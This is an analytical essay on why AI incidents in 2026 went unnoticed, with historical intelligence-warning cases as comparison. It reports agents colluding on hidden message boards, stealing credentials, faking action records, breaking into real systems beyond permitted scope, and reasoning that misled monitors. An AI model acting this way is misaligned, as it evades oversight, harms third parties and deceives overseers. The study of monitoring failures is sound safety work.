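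The late discovery of the Hugging Face attack also contributed to this episode. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them issue their own administrator credentials for the package server. Six days later, agents in a different evaluation found the key where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had learned of the attack on 13 July, it could have replaced the key before the later agents used it.

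### How much of the harm did delay cause?

The table below sorts the failures by type. The labels for May and July are partly guesses because OpenAI says little about who told whom.

| Failure | Type |
|---|---|
| The team that saw the message board in late May did not get it closed | Failed escalation, or wrong judgement |
| Staff took almost nine days to discover that agents had taken over the package server | Missing detection |
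| On-call staff advised on 27 June that the run need not stop | Wrong judgement |
| Leaders did not appreciate the message board on 5–6 July | Failed escalation |
| OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July | Wrong judgement, on incomplete information |
| No reported alert led OpenAI to act during the attack of 8–13 July | Missing detection |
| Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July | Slow review, slow containment, or both |

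Only the last is clearly a matter of speed, and it did not harm Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out six days earlier. Delay did matter for OpenAI's own systems, because the gains in the 19 July table depended almost entirely on the slow response.

Slow reviews and mistaken ones need different fixes, so it doesn't help to count a wrong judgement as an unfinished review. Counted that way, the whole period from May to July was a delay, and the review latency of the June alert was 23 days if nobody understood what the signals meant until 20 July. Hiring more reviewers would have shortened a queue, but OpenAI reports no queue in front of the June alert. OpenAI needed responders who treated unauthorised cooperation between agents as dangerous, and a rule that sent such findings to someone who could keep the tests closed.

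The best argument for blaming delay more is that the May sighting lost value over time. In late May, OpenAI could have closed the message board while the agents were still using it mainly to ask for missing files. By July, it was dealing with a model that had probably learned to look for such channels. Faster escalation would have made the later judgements easier, though people might still have got them wrong.

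### Would the later monitoring have helped?

OpenAI says in one sentence of its report that its August monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. It gives no method or data for this claim and doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page.

To give more than a day's warning, the monitor would have had to page someone before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents found the batch of Hugging Face credentials about five hours after that, so the monitor would have had to react to an earlier event. Possible triggers include the internet access and message board of 8 July, and a break-in on 9 July at a test environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

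There were enough warning signs to notice. One agent that came across the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of transcripts, but found none that planned to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would also have had many chances to catch them. By about 05:00 on 9 July, almost two days before the breach, 76 agents had posted to the board. If the monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each one and its errors were independent, which they probably were not, it would have had a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one.

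But OpenAI made its estimate after studying the attack for weeks. By then it had become better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts, and it says that hindsight helped. If some of those improvements went into the August monitor, the July attack isn't a fair test of it. The researchers' own searches suggest how much hindsight can matter. Their first searches for deception missed the faked records, and a later search designed to find them still missed an example by the agent that had founded the message board.

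A figure for false alarms is also missing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to hack. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitor had wrongly paged staff about 1% of them, responders would have received 200 false pages along with the true ones.

A timely page would have shown the evidence to a person, who might still not have acted on it. If responders had moved as fast as they did on 19 July, a day's notice would have let them begin stopping runs with more than 18 hours to spare. But on 27 June they had two weeks and the right facts, and they let the run continue. A timely page would have been more likely to stop the attack if OpenAI's later 30-minute pause rule had also been in place. That rule might have stopped the June run too, without any new monitor.

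Neither METR nor Redwood checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their agreement. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but does not say whether this was one of them. An outsider could test the claim by running the August monitor, unchanged, on every evaluation from early July and on some ordinary weeks, then counting the true and false pages. Testing whether staff would have acted is harder, because every responder at OpenAI now knows what happened.

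### Criticism from outside

On the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a critic argued against calling the METR and Redwood study independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and could decline to invite the researchers back if it disliked the result. Wijk and colleagues had disclosed much of this, including OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

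The study's limited scope seems a more serious problem than its redactions. OpenAI limited the study to 26 June through 13 July, which leaves out the May sighting and the 19 July response. The June alert falls within those dates, but OpenAI's handling of it was out of scope. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about why people did not stop the agents, although its evidence about what the agents did is strong.

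Its figures also depend heavily on AI. The researchers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that these copies made errors and often took the side of the agents they were reading about. The main figures are probably accurate, since OpenAI has confirmed at least one of them. OpenAI's own report did not say how many agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the company confirmed METR's count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

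Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July repairs support this view, because the agents got around them in only two days. OpenAI's plan goes beyond security controls to include changes to how it trains its models, wider monitoring, and clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate and who may end a run.

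OpenAI was also slow to tell the public about the early signs. Its statement of 21 July, including updates added a week later, mentions neither the May sighting nor the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI described the May message boards in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), many details were already public when the full report appeared on 26 August. The report's closing table of key events leaves out the May sighting and the June alert, which appear only in the main text.

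OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It says it is still examining the practices that shaped its detection and response before the attack. It has not said why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or what happened to the May team's observation.

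## How long did other AI incidents go unnoticed, and why?

OpenAI staff saw one of their agents' message boards in May 2026, more than two months before the company described it publicly. This was a disclosure delay, the time between a developer discovering an incident and telling the people affected or the public. Several other incidents in 2026 had discovery delays of weeks or months, meaning the developer took that long to find them. The dates when an incident happened and when it reached the news are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of delay.

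### Four dates for each incident

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a spying campaign by Claude customers | Start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Exact date unknown | 13 November 2025 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July for two, unknown for the third | 30 July |
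| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI agents leave messages on outside websites | May to July 2026 | Unknown for most sites | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | Unknown |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Week of 5 October | 9 October |

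The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were taking capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target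 was real.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which had happened before the other three. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Nobody stopped the session, which ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted real forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, and The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку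 по делу об убийстве* reports that the agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications.

Precise dates are public for only one of these cases. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect.

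### Finding out late and telling late

Philadelphia's police department said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip was unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another seven to ten days to tell the police, so detection accounted for about nine-tenths of the delay.

The break-ins also took much longer to discover than to disclose. The earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on the day in April when it happened. Anthropic sent notices three days after finding it and published three days after that. The January break-in went unnoticed for six to eight months, and the public heard of it less than six weeks after its discovery.

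In the Medicare case, it took 84 days to discover the incident and report it to the Australian government. Discovery took 44 to 74 of those days and reporting took the other 10 to 40, or between an eighth and almost half of the total. The ranges are wide because only the month of discovery is public.

For the outside websites, delayed disclosure may account for much more of the wait. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. Satter and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the company kept its agents' use of outside sites quiet for months. An OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but that doesn't establish when anyone at the company learned of a particular website.

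The four months between the Gemini test and Google's confirmation are even harder to interpret. Google may have noticed the problem the same day and said nothing until September, or it may have found out shortly before it confirmed the incident. The case can't be used as evidence of slow review until one of the missing dates becomes public.

Governments can shorten the delay before disclosure much more easily than the delay before detection. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration said on 9 October it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Like the legal deadlines that start at discovery, this requirement can be met only after a company has found the incident.

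### Why nobody noticed the break-ins

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its customers and its own coding agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

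If reviewers read 10% of runs at random, they have a 10% chance of reading the run that contains a one-off break-in, and a 34% chance of reading at least one of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Anthropic hasn't published its sampling rate. Even a reviewer who read one of these transcripts would still have had to recognise what it meant.

That would have been hard, because reviewers of a hacking test expect to see hacking, as with OpenAI's June alert. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines could reach the internet. A reviewer who didn't know this either might well have mistaken a real company for a realistic part of the test, as the models often did.

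Anthropic's test runs, like OpenAI's, lacked safeguards that the company normally applies to its released models. Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly, and when it wasn't, there was little else to raise an alert.

A prompt alert could have left hours to stop the publication of the PyPI package. At action 82 of 1,881, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet it saw was simulated. It published the package at around action 1,400. Anthropic says the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so if the actions were evenly spaced, 7 to 24 hours passed between that first clear sign and the publication. An alert after publication would have left hardly any time. PyPI's own security software removed the package within about an hour, but by then it had already started running on other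 people's machines.

### Alerts, victims and outsiders

GTG-1002 is the only case in the table in which the developer's own systems appear to have detected the activity while it was still going on. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent.

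Those ten days ran from detection to the end of the investigation. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The public learned of the operation about two months after detection. Nobody outside the company knows how long the group had been active before the first detection, so the case can't show that monitoring customers finds misuse quickly. It does show that understanding a large operation can take over a week even when the alert is correct and people act on it.

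Victims often failed to notice these incidents. Hugging Face discovered its intruders before OpenAI did, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing. Their attacker had exploited ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, which leaves few obvious traces. The Philadelphia police had marked the false tip as spam and never passed it to the centre that handles urgent information. As a result, it did not mislead an investigation, but nobody there had a reason to ask who had sent it.

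Outside researchers found the websites that OpenAI's agents had used. In early September, Reuters first reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded answers to a timed test on a wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, then gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. Swarmchasers, a group he belongs to, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

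According to Fortune (2026), agents made close to 30 edits to a wiki for a high school chemistry class between May and July, leaving one another links. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. Anyone could have read these pages at the time, but apparently nobody recognised them as the work of AI agents until people had seen a first example and knew what to look for.

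In a September study, the research organisation Transluce used another kind of public trace, the records of web scanning services. These services open a page on request and record the visit, and other people can often search those records. According to The Insider, Transluce found that agents that may have been OpenAI's had tried and failed to carry out a crude attack on the US Education Department's website.

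Such methods don't need the company's permission, but the researchers have to infer whose agents they are looking at, usually from names and writing habits. They also see only public activity, so they could not have found any of Anthropic's break-ins unless a victim had published its logs.

### How a search of old transcripts works

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had identified the three break-ins by the end of 24 July. The necessary records had existed since the spring, but finding the incidents took only two days once Anthropic had a reason to look.

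The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. To choose and examine so many transcripts quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. The first search missed the January break-in because it was in the overlooked set, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered it.

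Anthropic then cast a much wider net, with about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

The first stage makes the second practical, because without it Claude would have had to review 52 times as many transcripts. But any harmful transcript that lacked the expected signs would not have reached Claude.

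The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The people who designed the search also knew about these four beforehand, which made the test easier.

The definition of "severe" also matters. Anthropic discovered the false police tip less than three weeks after publishing this result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it far less serious than a break-in, but a reader of the September report could easily have concluded that little was left to find.

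OpenAI has re-read millions of its own training and evaluation runs. It probably found the Medicare incident this way, since it learned of the incident about two months later and then informed the Australian government itself. If so, the agent's visit to the portal was in OpenAI's records throughout June and July.

### What the searches gained

The gain for the victims was modest and late. Changing stolen passwords and looking for damage was still worthwhile after three months, but nobody could take back the data. Stopping the tests probably prevented more harm, because the connection was still open and models still had instructions to attack whatever they found.

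The stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements, and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. I think it was reasonable to put speed first, since the victims needed to know about their passwords well before anyone could explain the model's behaviour.

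Some of the later evidence came from an experiment on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time, without the surrounding reasoning. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in response to only about 1% of them.

When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A reviewer that sees the raw results before the model's explanation might do better, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, and Anthropic did not report testing it as a monitor.

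Anthropic also built a simulated test with similar features to see whether the problem persists. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. These monitors now run on its internal cybersecurity tests, where they can end a task and alert a person.

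### The incidents that are not in the table

Anthropic accounts for four of the seven rows, and Meta and xAI for none. These counts are weak evidence of whose models misbehave most, because a company appears in the table when it or outsiders search its records and publish what they find.

Incidents that a company finds quickly and handles quietly are also missing from the public record. Suppose developers had 100 incidents in a year and found 80 of them within a day and the other 20 after three months. If they published all 20 late discoveries, because victims had to be told, but only eight of the others, the median delay among published incidents would be three months, even though the median for all 100 was under a day.

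Published cases of customer misuse have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) says its September threat report describes notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. GTG-1002 was also notable, so its ten-day investigation may have been much longer than most.

The table omits incidents that nobody has found, which biases it in the other direction, much as unread alerts bias a team's average wait. At the end of July, Anthropic's earliest known break-in dated from April, but by September it dated from January. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

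In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that the company had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. The office asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The answers would let outsiders estimate how many incidents OpenAI had found but not disclosed, though not how many it had yet to find.

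## When is delay not the main fault?

Some of the most experienced writers on warning think most surprises happen because people misjudge information they have already read, or decide not to act on it. They think "read faster" is often the wrong lesson to draw from a disaster, even though investigators can usually find some record that people read too late.

### The case against waiting for the last sign

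Around 1972, Grabo argued in *Strategic Warning* that experience often showed the evidence of an attack getting worse as the attack approached. American officials had assumed for years that the evidence would improve, and so expected the clearest warning in the last days or hours. McManis later relied on a similar assumption when he wrote that forecasts become more reliable as the event nears.

An army preparing a large attack first has to move troops and supplies, which can take weeks or months and is almost impossible to hide. After that, it can attack at almost any time. The remaining steps, such as issuing ammunition and giving the final orders, are easy to conceal. An observer may therefore see fewer signs on the last day than a month earlier.

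Attackers also change the date. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which 51% began on schedule, 44% began late and 5% began early. Each postponement makes an accurate warning look like a false alarm. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date. He gave them the real one, 10 May 1940, a week ahead, but by then they had heard so many dates that they did not alert their forces.

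Grabo concluded that analysts should judge whether an enemy is preparing to attack, and keep to that judgement as long as the preparations remain in place. Officials who wait for final proof will be surprised, then blame slow collection and demand faster reporting. She thought the earlier collection and analysis mattered more, because analysts could have judged the attack probable long before the last messages arrived.

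Grabo's best example is the invasion of Czechoslovakia. American analysts gave their firmest warnings around 1 August 1968, when most of the invading troops were in position. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then reached a shaky political agreement, and the analysts relaxed, although Soviet troops were still moving into Poland. After the invasion, some officials complained that nobody had warned them specifically enough. Grabo replied that the collectors had done outstanding work. The analysts had put off judging whether Moscow would invade because they expected clearer evidence.

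Her approach has its own drawback, because readers tire of a warning that stays in force for months. In October 1969 American analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because their readers had begun to doubt it, though the analysts still believed it. They renewed the warning in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

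### How late reading weakens the larger picture

A judgement that rests on many signs also depends on whether someone has read them. Suppose analysts start with a 1% chance that a country is preparing an attack. Five independent signs then appear, each three times as likely if the country is preparing an attack as if it is not. An analyst who has read all five should put the chance at 71%. If two of them are still waiting to be translated, the analyst should put it at only 21%. The two unread signs make this difference even if neither mentions a date or a target.

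How much a delay matters depends on its length. When analysts build a picture over three months, taking two days to read each item does little harm, but taking three weeks, as happened with some of the Honolulu consulate's messages in 1941, does serious harm. Grabo's argument is therefore a strong case against spending heavily to save a few hours at the end, but a much weaker one against clearing a backlog of weeks. She acknowledged that most of the few late signs of the 1968 invasion reached Washington too late.

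Pressure for speed can also damage analysis. A Senate committee wrote in 1976, in a passage quoted by the Hoover Institution, that analysts hurrying to compile each day's traffic tended to lose sight of the accumulated evidence. An intelligence service that responds to a surprise by demanding more frequent reports may therefore make another surprise more likely.

Disbelief can cause a shortage of evidence. Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American agencies collected too little information about North Korea, mainly because they did not believe it would attack, according to Grabo. An inquiry that looked only for missing or late reports would have found some, but might have overlooked the disbelief that caused them.

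### Why people reject warnings they have read

In a later book, Grabo recalled a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using her methods had correctly forecast the North Korean attack and China's entry into the Korean War. A newcomer replied, "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you."

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) attributed major intelligence failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, and much less to analysts missing relevant data. He argued that the evidence is usually ambiguous, since troops near a border may be there to attack, to train or to threaten. Getting more evidence of the same kind, or getting it sooner, leaves analysts unsure what it means. Leaders make the decision, and they often dismiss correct estimates.

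Betts did not expect reorganisation to solve this. Reforms tend to fade, and remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate either create new problems or take more time than leaders have. Scepticism is also very likely to be right in most years. Betts repeated a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who dismissed every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and said he had been wrong only twice.

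The attacks of September 2001 fit this account quite well. Davis (2003) concluded from the public record that intelligence agencies had warned of a rising risk of a major attack inside the United States, and that officials had received the warning and believed it. Officials still did not take measures that matched the risk, such as much tougher screening of air passengers. Some observers called it an "inconvenient warning" because acting on it would have cost money and upset powerful interests, and faster translation would not have changed that.

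But part of Betts's argument is itself about delay, because an estimate that leaders have no time to read waits on their desks much as an intercept waits for a translator. When Betts worked briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, even he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his job. His argument also suits threats that develop slowly enough for a leader to consider them. It is much weaker when an intruder needs only minutes, because the harm is done before any leader hears of the alert.

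### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies mass near the front lines for days and knew that Soviet families were hurriedly leaving both countries. But its senior analysts were convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They believed Egypt's claim that its build-up was an exercise.

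Betts attributes the failure largely to people disregarding warning signs because the signs contradicted finished intelligence assessments. If the analysts had read further signs an hour or a day sooner, they would mostly have explained those away too.

An earlier false alarm had made things worse. Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October, but none came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was among those who had been wrong. The scholar Michael Handel told Betts that Elazar later complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. A correct forecast can also look wrong, because an attacker who sees the other side prepare may call off the attack.

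Timing did matter at the end, because most of Israel's soldiers were reservists who needed days to mobilise fully and reach the front. In the early hours of 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin around sunset that day. Israel's leaders ordered a large mobilisation that morning, and the attack began at about two in the afternoon. Had the same report come two days earlier, it might have overcome the analysts' doubts and allowed Israel to put far more troops in place. Still, the signs Israel already had would have justified calling up some reservists earlier, so the main fault was in judgement.

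Reformers then proposed new bodies for Israel, including a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. Betts identified an existing American counterpart to each proposal, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the secondary school, and the other two were her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

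In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). Software detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The flag and the ban both came in June 2025, so review took a month at most and left more than seven months in which somebody could have acted.

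*OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. According to The Next Web (2026), these employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm, but the leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold".

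That threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI found no credible or imminent planning. It defended its caution by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

The weak point is the word "imminent" in the threshold. Grabo considered timing the aspect of an attack that analysts can predict least reliably, and a rule that requires imminence excludes early warnings, which leave the most time to act. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even reviewers who understood the user's state of mind perfectly might have had to conclude that she did not meet the threshold.

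OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means or timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the same account today. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still describes the test for notifying police as an "imminent and credible risk". Which accounts the company refers will depend a lot on how flexibly reviewers interpret that test.

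The Government of British Columbia (2026) went further, accusing OpenAI of failing to report "explicit, flagged threats". NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers 30 complaints by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended a referral and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, was involved in the original decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the deeper problem is letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

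Experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also argued for caution about requiring companies to refer accounts to the police. Suppose one in every 1,000 accounts referred belongs to someone who would otherwise kill eight people, and the police prevent a tenth of such attacks. A thousand referrals would save 0.8 lives on average, and the police would investigate 999 people who were planning nothing of the kind. Many people would accept that trade. But these invented figures could easily be ten times too high or too low, and OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to replace them.

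Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented this attack. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with the police. Detection also failed, because she opened a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. None of this suggests that slow review was the problem. People looked at the evidence in time and decided that it did not call for further action, as with the alert that OpenAI's staff reviewed promptly in June 2026.

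### Six minutes in November 1979

Haste can be far more dangerous than delay. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter planes took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command plane left the ground without him.

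Officers in the command centres held an urgent conference and checked with the satellite and radar stations that should have picked up the missiles first. None had detected a launch. The check took about six minutes. The attack shown on the screens came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system by mistake.

The check worked because it used evidence separate from the warning screens. A real attack would also have shown up on the satellites and radars. If the officers had only had the warning computer display the attack again, they would have seen the same missiles.

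Six minutes was a long time to spend checking the warning. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten minutes. If the attack had been real, the check would have used a fifth of the time in the first case and more than half in the second. But a president who launched missiles in response to a test scenario would have started a nuclear war, and nobody could have recalled the missiles.

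### When another check is worth the wait

The same comparison applies to any alert. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, W the harm from responding to a false alarm, and D the extra harm that happens during the check if the alert is true. Assume for now that the check always gives the right answer.

Somebody who responds at once runs an expected cost of (1 − p)·W, since the alert may be false. Somebody who checks first avoids that cost but runs an expected cost of p·D, since the alert may be true. The cost of responding to a real threat drops out because both of them pay it. The check is therefore worthwhile as long as

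(1 − p) · W > p · D

or, rearranged, as long as p is below W/(W + D).

This agrees with the stolen-password example, where a six-hour check was worth making before shutting down the whole network but not before locking one account.

In 1979, the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch would have been enormous. If such a launch is 1,000 times as bad as losing six minutes in a real attack, checking is worthwhile unless the officers are more than 99.9% sure that the attack is real. Sending up fighter planes by mistake would have done little more than use fuel and put the crews at some risk, so it made sense to do that immediately. Weighing each possible response separately lets people take minor, reversible precautions while they check whether a drastic response is justified.

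Real checks make mistakes, which reduces their value. In the network example, a perfect check is worth $22,000 more than an immediate shutdown. If the check identifies only 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real intrusions, its advantage falls to $5,500.

After each check, the people responsible have to apply the rule again with new numbers. An alert that has survived one good check is more likely to be true, and further waiting often does more harm than the first wait did, so at some point it is better to act. If there is a deadline, D rises sharply when the check would run past it. The rule also doesn't justify waiting while nobody checks the alert, because leaving it unread for six hours brings the harm of delay without changing p.

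Referring an account to the police can be a way to check whether the user is dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers could see what the user had typed, but probably not whether she had access to guns, which the police could have investigated. If the account was harmless, referring it would have done some damage, but much less than treating every flagged user as a would-be killer.

### What late reading is still good for

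Reading a record after the harm has happened cannot prevent that harm, but it may still show who was responsible and help prevent the next one. These uses can remain valuable for years.

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent Moscow telegrams in a cipher that nobody can break if each page of its key is used only once. In 1942 the Soviet organisation that printed the keys produced duplicate pages. The duplicates let American codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 messages, in a project later called VENONA. They started work in 1943 but did not read much until 1946, after the war had ended.

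In 1949, investigators used messages sent in 1944 to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, and identifying Fuchs could not undo the leak. But he was still working at Britain's atomic research centre, so his arrest in February 1950 ended his access to new secrets. His confession also helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold, who led them to other members of the network.

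An investigation that begins long after the events can still have a deadline. By the spring of 1951 the decrypts had pointed to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had spied in Washington during the war and now headed the Foreign Office's American department. He fled in May, before anyone questioned him. The decrypts also identified Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had worked on the bomb. The FBI could not use them in court without revealing the decryption project, Hall did not confess, and he never stood trial.

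In the spring of 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German naval messages days or weeks after the Germans had sent them. A submarine on the surface could cover more than 200 nautical miles in a day, so a week-old position was of little use to an officer choosing a convoy's route. But the old messages were still useful because they showed how the German navy organised its patrols and reports.

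Reading old messages also helped Harry Hinsley, a young analyst at Bletchley, work out that isolated German weather ships in the North Atlantic carried settings for the naval Enigma, the machine that encrypted the messages. The Royal Navy captured one of these ships in May and another in June. With the papers from both ships, the codebreakers could read the June and July traffic with little delay, and the Admiralty could steer convoys around the submarines.

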